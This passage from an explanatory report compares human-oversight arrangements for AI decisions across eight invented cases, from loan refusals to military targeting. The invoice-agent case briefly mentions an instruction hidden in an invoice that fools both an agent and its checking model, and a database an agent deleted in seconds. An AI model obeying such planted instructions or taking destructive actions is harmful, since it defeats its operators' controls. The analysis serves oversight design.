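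Air traffic control raised a different problem because aircraft can't stop in mid-air while a controller decides what to do. Controllers can accept, change or override the AI's suggested route, ask a pilot or supervisor to verify it, or switch off part of the system. The completed template lists heavy workload as a way this oversight can fail, and a supervisor can respond by splitting a busy sector of airspace in two. Under Google's grid, the controllers would get the same scores however busy the airspace was.

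This is modest evidence that the template works. The researchers who designed it also ran the trials, and they judged it by whether it helped them think through the arrangement, not by whether anyone caught more errors. They found that good answers require experts in the technology and in AI governance, along with people who do the job. A completed template also describes an arrangement but does not show whether it is good enough for the decision.

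Military researchers have used tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an invented situation. Between September 2020 and June 2021, UNIDIR held a series of these exercises with 198 experts from 75 countries. Participants discussed what happens when armed forces add autonomy to different steps of the targeting cycle, the process by which they select and attack targets. *Table-Top Exercises on the Human Element and Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Persi Paoli, 2023) groups the findings into technological, military, legal and scenario-based considerations and lists open questions.

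Bruun (2024) built a similar exercise around variations of one invented weapon, the Alpha-100. Because most of the weapon stays the same, it should be easier to see which feature changes people's minds than with unrelated examples. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute that ran the exercise, participants discussed which prohibitions, limits and requirements each use would need, on legal, ethical, policy or operational grounds. It helps to record those grounds because a commander who objects that the weapon might hit the wrong vehicle may change her mind if it becomes more accurate, but someone who thinks a machine should never choose whom to kill will not.

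Setting limits through expert discussion has two weaknesses. A confident speaker can sway the other experts, and people who live near a likely target might choose different limits.

### From cases to a rule

An organisation can combine the strengths of these exercises in one procedure. Suppose the insurer wants to decide which refusals a person must read before the letter goes out. The results below are invented.

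The insurer begins with clear cases. A person probably doesn't need to review the refusal of a 40-euro claim for spoiled food on a policy that ended a year ago, but does need to review a refusal that accuses a family of burning down its own house. If people disagree even about these cases, the wording is probably at fault. The insurer then adds borderline cases, such as the 3,000-euro burst-pipe claim. Each case specifies the sum, the reason for refusal, how urgently the customer needs the money, how easily the insurer can reverse the decision, how often the AI is wrong about such claims, and how long a reviewer would have.

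Next, the insurer changes one fact at a time. If people want someone to read a 3,000-euro claim but not an otherwise identical 300-euro claim, the sum matters to them. With six facts that can each take two values, this requires seven cases, the original and one for each change. But these cases can't show how facts combine. For example, the sum might matter only when the customer needs the money at once. Testing every combination would take $2^6 = 64$ cases, which is too many for one person, but each person could judge a random eight.

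Customers who have had a claim refused, claims handlers and outside experts judge the cases separately, and give their reasons before any discussion. Suppose that, out of 40 cases, most customers and most handlers want a reader in 18, and neither group does in 10. In another 10, only the customers want one, and in the last 2, only the handlers do. The two groups agree on 28 cases, or 70%, but some of that agreement would happen by chance. A standard measure called Cohen's kappa allows for this:

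$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, if each group kept its usual rate of answers but ignored the details of the case. The customers want a reader in 70% of cases and the handlers in 50%, so $p_e$ is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.5. Kappa is therefore 0.4, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The insurer should also measure agreement within each group, because a group's majority answer doesn't show whether its members were split as closely as 11 to 9.

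The insurer can use the disagreements to decide what to investigate next. Suppose that eight of the ten cases where only the customers want a reader involve suspected fraud. If the handlers don't want a reader because they think one would seldom recognise a false suspicion, the insurer can test whether they're right. If the customers want one because they think a machine shouldn't call them dishonest, no test will settle the disagreement. Someone accountable for the choice, such as the insurer's board or a regulator, then has to make it and explain it.

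The insurer turns the pattern into a rule, for example that a person reads every refusal above 1,000 euros and every refusal that alleges dishonesty. The rule might match the judges' majority view in 36 of the 40 cases, but the insurer wrote it to fit those cases, so it needs to be tested on new cases with new judges. If it matches their view in 14 of 20 new cases, the success rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 88%. About 80 new cases would narrow the interval to roughly ten points either side. The cases where the rule and the judges disagree also show what the rule lacks. Perhaps the judges wanted a person to read refusals of small claims from customers who had no heating.

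Finally, the insurer checks the facts assumed in its cases against real records. Suppose the cases assumed that the AI is wrong on 7% of the refusals the rule covers, and that readers catch 60% of its errors and wrongly override 3% of its correct decisions. In 1,000 such refusals, readers would correct 42 of the 70 errors and add about 28, leaving about 14 fewer errors. If a test with planted errors shows that readers catch only 30%, they would correct 21 and still add about 28. The rule would then produce about 7 more errors than having no readers, even if every judge had supported it.

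As a related check, the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) recommends that organisations monitor the results of the reviews people request, because frequent changes to decisions may point to a fault in the system. This takes little effort, but it covers only the people who object.

### When the answers mislead

The wording of a case can change people's answers even when the facts stay the same. For *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. In one group, 72% chose a programme that would save 200 people for certain over a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. A second group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, which is the same outcome, and only 22% chose it.

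"Decides 95% of claims correctly" and "gets 500 claims a day wrong" can likewise describe the same AI, but the first sounds much better. The insurer can give each wording to a random half of the judges and treat a case as settled only if both halves reach the same answer. It could test its description of the technology in the same way. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of AI may have influenced their results, and suggest that researchers compare several definitions.

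People may also accept in practice what they reject when asked about a hypothetical case. In the early 1930s the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple, and only one of the 251 hotels and restaurants they visited turned them away. Months later he wrote to ask these businesses whether they would accept Chinese guests, and more than 90% of those that replied said no (*Attitudes vs. Actions*, 1934). The people who replied may not have been the ones who had served the couple, and LaPiere's presence may have helped, but answering a question about strangers is still different from dealing with guests in person.

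In the same way, a customer who says in a survey that only people should decide claims may be delighted with an automatic payment after five minutes. Another may approve of automated refusals until she gets one. The insurer could test for such changes with a small trial in which customers choose between an automated decision and a human one, after being told the honest waiting time for each, and are asked again once they have the result. A long wait for a person would make their choices harder to interpret.

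The most serious distortion comes from how the cases describe the human reviewer. In the Swiss survey, she "always" checks the decision and intervenes when necessary. In the ICO's example, a human resources manager reviews the data. Neither case describes a reviewer who is tired, has already gone through 429 files or would lose a bonus for disagreeing. The ICO's own work on recruitment found that many employers wrongly thought a person made their decisions, which suggests that careful reviewers are rarer in practice than in examples.

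The remedy is to give the invented reviewer a realistic job. Claims handlers can supply the details, such as how many files she reads a day, what is on her screen and what happens if she disagrees with the AI. Half of the judges could then read about a reviewer with ten minutes and a 60% catch rate, and the other half about one with 58 seconds and whatever catch rate the insurer has measured at that speed. If the judges want human review only in the ten-minute version, an insurer that gives its reviewers 58 seconds can't claim that they support its process.

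The answers also go out of date. In Switzerland, the share of "human only" answers rose by 7.5 percentage points in 17 months. An insurer that relies on such judgements should put some of the same cases to new judges every year or so, and whenever a new model changes the error rates stated in the cases.

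## Eight hypothetical cases from different sectors

The insurer's cases all concern claims, so they can't show how the right arrangement varies with the kind of decision. The eight cases below range from a small loan to a military target. Every number in the table is invented, although real volumes and time limits guided several of them.

| Case | Decisions a day | Time available | AI error rate | Cost of an error, and whether anyone can reverse it | Does the person affected know? |
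|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Small loan | 6,000 applications, 2,400 refusals | A minute | 5% of refusals | About 60 euros; a later approval mostly repairs it | Yes |
| 2. Job applicants | 500 CVs | A week | 10% of rejections | A lost chance of a job; permanent once the job is filled | Only that the employer chose someone else |
| 3. Breast scans | 400 scans, 2 or 3 with cancer | Two weeks | AI alone misses 20% of cancers | A late diagnosis, sometimes fatal | Not until symptoms or the next screening |
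| 4. Disability benefit | 80 proposed cuts | Several weeks | 10% of proposed cuts | 600 euros a month; back pay doesn't reverse an eviction | Yes, but some are too ill to object |
| 5. Election video | 80,000 flagged videos, 2,000 about the election | An hour or two | 15% of election flags | Misled voters or silenced speakers; permanent after the vote | The uploader does; viewers don't |
| 6. Driverless taxi | 200 encounters with 40 closed roads | Seconds to stop, minutes to wait | 2% of encounters | A death, or a blocked street | Road workers get no warning |
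| 7. Invoice agent | 300 invoices | Until 4 p.m. for payments, under a second for deletions | 1% of payments; one wrongful deletion per 10,000 invoices | About 2,000 euros, often recoverable; lost records may not be | Unpaid suppliers do; a deletion may go unnoticed |
| 8. Military target | 100 nominated buildings | 24 hours | 4% of nominations | Deaths | No |

The operator's scores use Google's grid, which rates awareness, input and control from 0 to 3. They show how much of each the operator needs in the best arrangement, which is often more than operators have today. No panel has assessed these cases, so the verdicts are open to dispute.

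### 1. Refusal of a small online loan

A lender in the EU uses AI to decide applications for loans of about 1,000 euros. Its volume is realistic for one company. Upstart, an American online lender, made 558,000 loans in the second quarter of 2026, or about 6,100 a day (PYMNTS, *Upstart Loan Originations Jump 50% as It Preps Bank Launch*, 2026). In the third quarter of 2025, 91% of its loans needed no human intervention by the company (PYMNTS, *Upstart Says Originations Leap as Consumer Credit Strength Improves*).

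Suppose a wrong refusal costs the applicant 60 euros and a wrong approval costs the lender 400. After a wrong approval, Article 18 of the EU's new consumer credit directive, which Lawplayer reproduces, stops the lender from cancelling the loan or worsening its terms because it assessed the customer incorrectly, unless the customer knowingly withheld or falsified information. If a review costs 4 euros, and reviewers catch 60% of errors and wrongly override 3% of correct refusals, the review formula shows that a review is worth its cost only when the refusal has more than a 33% chance of being wrong. The average refusal has only a 5% chance of being wrong, so having staff review all 2,400 refusals would cost more than it saved.

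Review on request is the best main safeguard because the customer knows about the refusal and can send a payslip that the AI never had. If that raises the catch rate to 90% and lowers the wrongful-override rate to 1%, the threshold falls to 14%. The directive also requires this safeguard when a lender automates the credit check. According to Mondaq, the customer may ask for a clear explanation, express a view, and have the lender review both the assessment and the decision. Regulation Tomorrow (2023) reports that member states had to apply these rules from 20 November 2026. Automated refusal without a review is therefore unacceptable, however carefully the lender sets its limits. Referral, decisions with AI advice and approval of each refusal are acceptable but expensive.

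The reviewer needs scores of 3 for awareness, 2 for input and 2 for control, because she has to investigate one customer's case and explain it. Google's example of a useful explanation is that the applicant would have received the loan if their weekly income had been $2,500 instead of $2,400.

Somebody should also audit a sample of refusals and watch the totals. In 2025 Upstart's model tightened credit in response to risk signals that later returned to normal, and the share of applications that became loans fell from 23.9% to 20.6%, according to American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals*. Upstart (2025) reported 428,056 loans for the quarter with the lower rate, which implies about 2.1 million applications and about 69,000 fewer loans than the earlier rate would have produced. A reviewer who reads one refusal at a time would probably not notice this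 change.

A privacy lawyer might still object to automated refusals, because staff could decide the applications by the next day, so automation isn't "necessary" for the contract. The lender would answer that customers want a decision within a minute. They disagree about whether speed is part of what the customer is buying. European regulators' guidance favours the lawyer, so a careful lender would ask for explicit consent and offer a next-day human decision to anyone who doesn't consent.

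The verdict changes if other lenders can see the refusal. One mistaken refusal could then lead to several more and cost the applicant, say, 2,000 euros. The threshold falls to 1.3%, and a person should read every refusal before the lender records it. At six minutes each, that takes 30 reviewers. A cheaper solution would be to keep refusals private until customers have had a month to contest them.

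### 2. Rejection of job applicants from their CVs

A British employer receives 500 CVs a day. Software first removes applicants who lack a licence that the law requires for the job, which leaves 300. A recruiter then reads each remaining CV with the AI's assessment beside it and decides whom to interview. At four minutes per CV, this takes 20 hours a day, so the employer needs three recruiters. Each recruiter scores 2 for awareness because she needs to know how the software typically misreads a CV, 1 for input because she needs to be able to correct a wrong date, and 2 for control because she needs to be able to reject the software's advice.

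This is the best arrangement because applicants don't know that software rejected them, so they won't request a review. Having the AI rank all 500 applicants and a recruiter read only the top 50 is unacceptable for the same reason, and it would also go against the UK regulator's advice on recruitment. A recruiter can approve rejections that the AI has prepared, provided they open each CV.

Recruiters can't be the only protection against discrimination, because the human resources and banking staff in the European experiment didn't remove the AI's bias. One named manager should also compare results across groups. Suppose recruiters choose 24% of men and 20% of women for interview. If they consider 150 men and 150 women in one day, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −5 to 13 percentage points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. After 20 working days at the same rates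 and volume, the interval runs from about 2 to 6 points, and the manager has good reason to investigate.

Some human resources directors would accept the AI ranking because they think audited software treats people more evenly than tired recruiters do. Their opponents think a person should read every application. The two sides disagree about whether to judge fairness by results across groups or by the attention each person receives. The directors' case also depends on the software's error rate, which employers seldom know because they never see how rejected applicants would have done the job. An employer could learn something about that rate by interviewing a few rejected applicants chosen at random.

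Now suppose the employer tells applicants within a day that software rejected them and why, and keeps the job open for two weeks. UK law allows automated rejection with these safeguards if a person will reconsider the decision. If the software rejects 450 applicants and a tenth object, reviewing those 45 cases at 15 minutes each takes about 11 hours. Automated ranking would then be acceptable, although the manager would still have to compare the groups.

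### 3. Reading of breast scans

A screening programme reads 400 scans a day, which takes 800 readings if two radiologists read each scan. In the best arrangement, one radiologist reads every scan with the AI's marks and a second reads the 10% that the AI scores as riskiest, for a total of 440 readings. The deciding evidence for this arrangement is the large Swedish trial, in which a similar one found more cancers with far less reading.

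Having the AI and one radiologist read each scan independently is also acceptable, as is keeping two radiologists. Relying on patients to request a human review is unacceptable, because a woman whose tumour the AI missed wouldn't know to ask for one.

The radiologist needs 2 for awareness, 0 for input and 2 for control. She needs no power over the inputs because she sees the image itself. But if she reads 50 scans a day, she will see a cancer only about once every three days, which is too rarely to notice if the AI starts missing more of them. In the radiology example that Gaube and colleagues describe, a senior radiologist therefore audits decisions and a clinical safety officer watches for a gradual decline. A committee can restrict the AI to certain groups of patients, and the clinical lead can suspend it.

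Experts could reasonably disagree about whether the AI should be allowed to clear the least risky scans alone. Suppose it would clear 200 scans a day, and one in 5,000 of them shows a cancer. A radiologist who would find half of these cancers would have to read 10,000 scans to find one, which takes 167 hours at a minute each. A supporter would spend those hours on patients with symptoms. An opponent would doubt that the hospital would use the time that way, or that the rate would stay at one in 5,000. For now the opponent has the better argument, because a radiologist still read every scan in the Swedish trial.

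If the programme buys a new type of scanner, it should go back to two radiologists until it has tested the AI on the new images. The Swedish trial used only one type of machine. A short test won't measure the AI's detection rate precisely. In 5,000 scans there might be 30 cancers, and if the AI marked 27 of them, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 73% to 98%.

### 4. A cut to an existing disability benefit

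An agency uses AI to reassess people who receive a disability benefit. Each day the AI proposes to cut the payments of 80 people, and it is wrong about eight. The best arrangement is for a caseworker to decide each cut, with the AI's advice, after reading the medical evidence and hearing from the recipient. Payments continue until the caseworker decides. If each case takes 90 minutes, the agency needs 15 caseworkers.

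Canada's rule for lasting, hard-to-reverse decisions and Google's advice on existing benefits both support having a person review each case before someone's income is cut. A caseworker may approve a decision the AI has prepared if she opens the evidence. Having the AI refer only uncertain cases to her is unacceptable, because it would cut some people's income by mistake without anyone reading their files.

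Relying on recipients to object is also unacceptable, as Robodebt showed, but the agency still needs an appeals process as well as the caseworker's review. If she catches 60% of wrong cuts and wrongly overrides 3% of right ones, the same rates as in the loan case, she would correct about five of the eight wrong cuts and cancel about two of the 72 right ones. Around three people a day would still lose money they were entitled to, and someone other than the original caseworker should hear their appeals. The caseworker needs 3 for awareness, 2 for input and 2 for control, so that she can find out what the AI relied on and add a doctor's letter.

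A finance official might want to stop payments at once and repay anyone who turns out to be entitled. A disability charity would want payments to continue. Another month of payments to the 72 people whose cuts are right costs 43,200 euros, or 5,400 for each of the eight people the AI got wrong. They disagree about who should bear the cost while it is uncertain which cuts are right. The charity's position is stronger because an agency can absorb that cost, while a person who misses the rent may lose a home.

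If the AI proposes an increase instead of a cut, the agency should pay it immediately and check a sample of increases later. This works only if the agency promises not to reclaim overpayments from people who could not have noticed the mistake.

### 5. Removal of a video during an election

Two weeks before a national election, an online platform's AI flags 80,000 videos a day as possible breaches of the platform's rules. YouTube handled a similar volume between July and September 2018, when it removed 7.8 million videos, or about 85,000 a day. According to Google, its AI was the first to flag 81% of them, and 74% of those had no views before removal. Speed helps, but Google also acknowledged that AI made many errors when a decision depended on context. For instance, software may mistake a satirical sketch about a candidate for a false report.

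The platform should therefore refer videos to reviewers by subject. The AI can remove ordinary spam and exact copies of videos that staff have already judged, but a person decides about the 2,000 election videos. At 12 minutes each, this takes 50 reviewers a day, or about 17 at any hour. Until a reviewer decides, the platform leaves the video up but stops recommending it. The platform also needs reserve reviewers, because if 400 flagged videos arrive in the hour after a debate, 17 reviewers will need almost five hours to clear them.

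Having staff approve every removal is acceptable if the platform can afford it, but reviewing the other 78,000 videos at three minutes each would require nearly 490 more reviewers. Automatic removal of election videos is unacceptable if the appeal comes after the vote. The EU's Digital Services Act also prohibits platforms from deciding complaints by software alone. The reviewer needs a score of 2 for awareness, 1 for input and 2 for control, and she must be able to add context such as the original footage.

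Pausing recommendations slows 1,700 videos a day that break the rules and 300 that don't. An election official would probably accept that tradeoff, while a free-speech campaigner would want all 2,000 to circulate normally until a person has decided on them. The official assumes that a false video can do its damage before anyone answers it, and the campaigner assumes that rivals and journalists will have time to reply. With two weeks left, a pause of an hour or two seems acceptable because the platform can end it with little lasting harm.

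With an hour until the polls close, human review is too slow. The platform may then automatically remove false claims that software can check against an official record, such as a wrong closing time for polling stations. It should leave up anything that needs interpretation, because it couldn't restore a wrongly removed video in time.

### 6. A driverless taxi at an unmarked road closure

A company runs 1,000 driverless taxis with 25 remote helpers on duty. On a typical day, its cars come across 40 closed roads that aren't on their maps, and an average of five cars reach each one. On-call help is the best main safeguard. In a letter to US Senator Edward Markey, the driverless truck company Aurora (2026) gives an unusual road closure as an example of when a truck may benefit from human judgment. If nobody answers, the truck is supposed to do something safe, such as pull off the freeway.

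Live monitoring is unacceptable as the main safeguard because a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 70 metres in the five seconds a helper might need to understand the scene.

On-call help fails when a car mistakes the closed road for an open one, which happens four times a day in this example. The company could have the first car that recognises a closure warn the rest. If the cars' mistakes were independent, that would reduce the four errors to fewer than one a day. But all five cars run the same software, so they may all misread the same closure. In November three Waymo cars entered the same construction closure. The company therefore needs operating limits based on information from outside the car, such as reports from road crews. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules that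 partly meet this need. Emergency officials can close an area to driverless cars electronically, and the company must direct its cars out within two minutes. It must also answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds.

The helper needs a 2 for awareness, a 1 for input and a 2 for control. Waymo's cars can reject a helper's advice, which makes sense if the advice is to move. But an instruction to stay put should be binding, because waiting by mistake is usually safer than moving by mistake.

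Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that the car and its remote assistant must be acceptably safe in combination. Companies say remote assistance is safe because the car refuses dangerous advice, but *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, describes a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from an assistant. The incident supports Koopman because bad advice led the car to do something dangerous. All seven companies in that investigation refused to disclose how often assistants intervene, so outsiders can't yet judge whether the combination is safe.

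Answering the cars one by one is no longer acceptable during a power cut. If 400 of them ask for help at once and each answer takes 30 seconds, the last car waits eight minutes, perhaps in the middle of a junction. The company therefore needs a single command that moves the whole fleet. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves. It has since begun giving cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

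### 7. A software agent that pays invoices and can delete records

A wholesaler's software agent reads 300 invoices a day, matches them with orders and pays them. It also has a login that can delete records, and it can access the only backup.

The best arrangement treats payments and deletions differently. The agent can't delete anything, and an employee removes old records once a week. If an invoice matches an order, lists a known bank account and is for less than 5,000 euros, the agent schedules the payment for 4 p.m., and staff can cancel it until then. Payments to a new bank account or for a larger sum need approval from an employee, who phones the supplier on a number from an earlier file. If 20 invoices a day need approval and each takes six minutes, that adds up to two hours a day.

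Live monitoring is unacceptable for the deletions because they can happen too quickly for the employee to intervene. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds. Approving every step is also unacceptable. If each invoice takes eight steps, she would face 2,400 requests a day, or one every 12 seconds, and would soon stop reading them. She needs 2 for awareness, 1 for input and 3 for control, because the safety of this arrangement depends mainly on the limits she sets.

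Some engineers would let the agent delete records if a second AI model approved each deletion. Google's system for cooling its data centres, for example, verified the AI's actions in two layers before carrying them out. At 300 invoices a day, the agent attempts a wrongful deletion about every 33 working days. If the second model misses 5% of these attempts, one gets through about every two and a half years. This estimate assumes the two models fail independently. If a fraudster hides an instruction in an invoice and it fools both models, the second gives no protection. A ban takes up only a few minutes of an employee's time each week, so it is the better choice for the wholesaler.

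The agent could delete duplicate records by itself if the wholesaler kept a tested backup that the agent couldn't reach. Staff would then have a month to restore deleted records. But restoring a record wouldn't recover a payment that the agent sent twice because the record of the first payment was missing.

### 8. Nomination of a military target

An AI system nominates 100 buildings a day for attack, and four of them are civilian. Each strike is at least 24 hours away. The best arrangement is for an analyst to identify each building independently, using recent images and other fresh sources. The analyst receives the coordinates but not the AI's reasons. If the AI and the analyst both identify a military target, a commander decides whether to strike it. At two hours per building, this takes 25 analysts.

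The reports about the school in Minab are the deciding reason to reject simple approval. An officer who approves nominations after reading the same outdated record would probably pass all four civilian buildings each day, or 120 in a 30-day month. If analysts with separate sources miss 10% of the errors, 12 would get through. That is still terrible, and the commander should cut the number of nominations and give analysts more time for each. The armed forces could measure the miss rate by adding ten known civilian buildings to the analysts' list each day and counting how many they pass as military.

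Referring only uncertain cases to a person is unacceptable because nobody would verify the AI's confident mistakes. Relying on objections is also unacceptable, since the people in the building don't know they are on a list. The analyst may see the AI's nomination first if she has to confirm it from a separate source. An operating limit should also block any target that nobody has verified recently. Between them, the analyst and the commander need 3 for awareness, 2 for input and 3 for control.

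Some people would reject AI nominations however carefully analysts check them, while others would accept them under this arrangement. The first group thinks choosing whom to attack is a moral judgement that a person has to make from the beginning. The second sees a nomination as a factual claim about a building, which leaves the moral judgement to the commander. Better error rates can't settle that disagreement, but the pace of the work is relevant to it. A commander who receives 100 nominations a day has less than five minutes for each in an eight-hour shift, which leaves little time for moral judgement.

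If a missile will hit a ship in 20 seconds, an analyst has no time to verify the target. The best arrangement is for the commander to set limits in advance and for an operator to watch the system and be able to stop it. American policy allows this for some ship defences. This arrangement is best only because the target is a missile; if it were a truck with people in it, having just 20 seconds to decide would usually be a reason not to fire.

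### The cases and approaches compared

"Best" marks the main safeguard in the best arrangement, and "OK" marks an acceptable alternative. A plus sign marks a useful addition that isn't enough by itself, and "No" marks an approach that is unacceptable as the main safeguard. An asterisk means informed people dispute the verdict, and a dash means the approach doesn't fit the case or plays no part in the verdict. The last row gives the operator's scores for awareness, input and control. Every case needs somebody who can switch the system off, so the table leaves that approach out.

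| Approach | Loan | CVs | Scans | Benefit | Video | Taxi | Agent | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating limits | No | + | – | – | + | + | Best* | + |
| Decision with AI advice | OK | Best | Best | Best | – | – | – | OK* |
| Approval of each output | OK | OK | – | OK | OK | – | No | No |
| Two independent readings | – | – | OK | – | – | – | – | Best* |
| Referral or checkpoints | OK | No* | No* | No | Best | – | Best | No |
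| Live monitoring | + | – | + | – | – | No | No | – |
| On-call help | – | – | – | – | – | Best* | – | – |
| Delay or undo period | – | – | – | +* | +* | – | + | – |
| Sampling audit | + | + | + | – | – | – | – | – |
| Review on request | Best* | No | No | + | + | – | – | No |
| Operator's scores | 3, 2, 2 | 2, 1, 2 | 2, 0, 2 | 3, 2, 2 | 2, 1, 2 | 2, 1, 2 | 2, 1, 3 | 3, 2, 3 |
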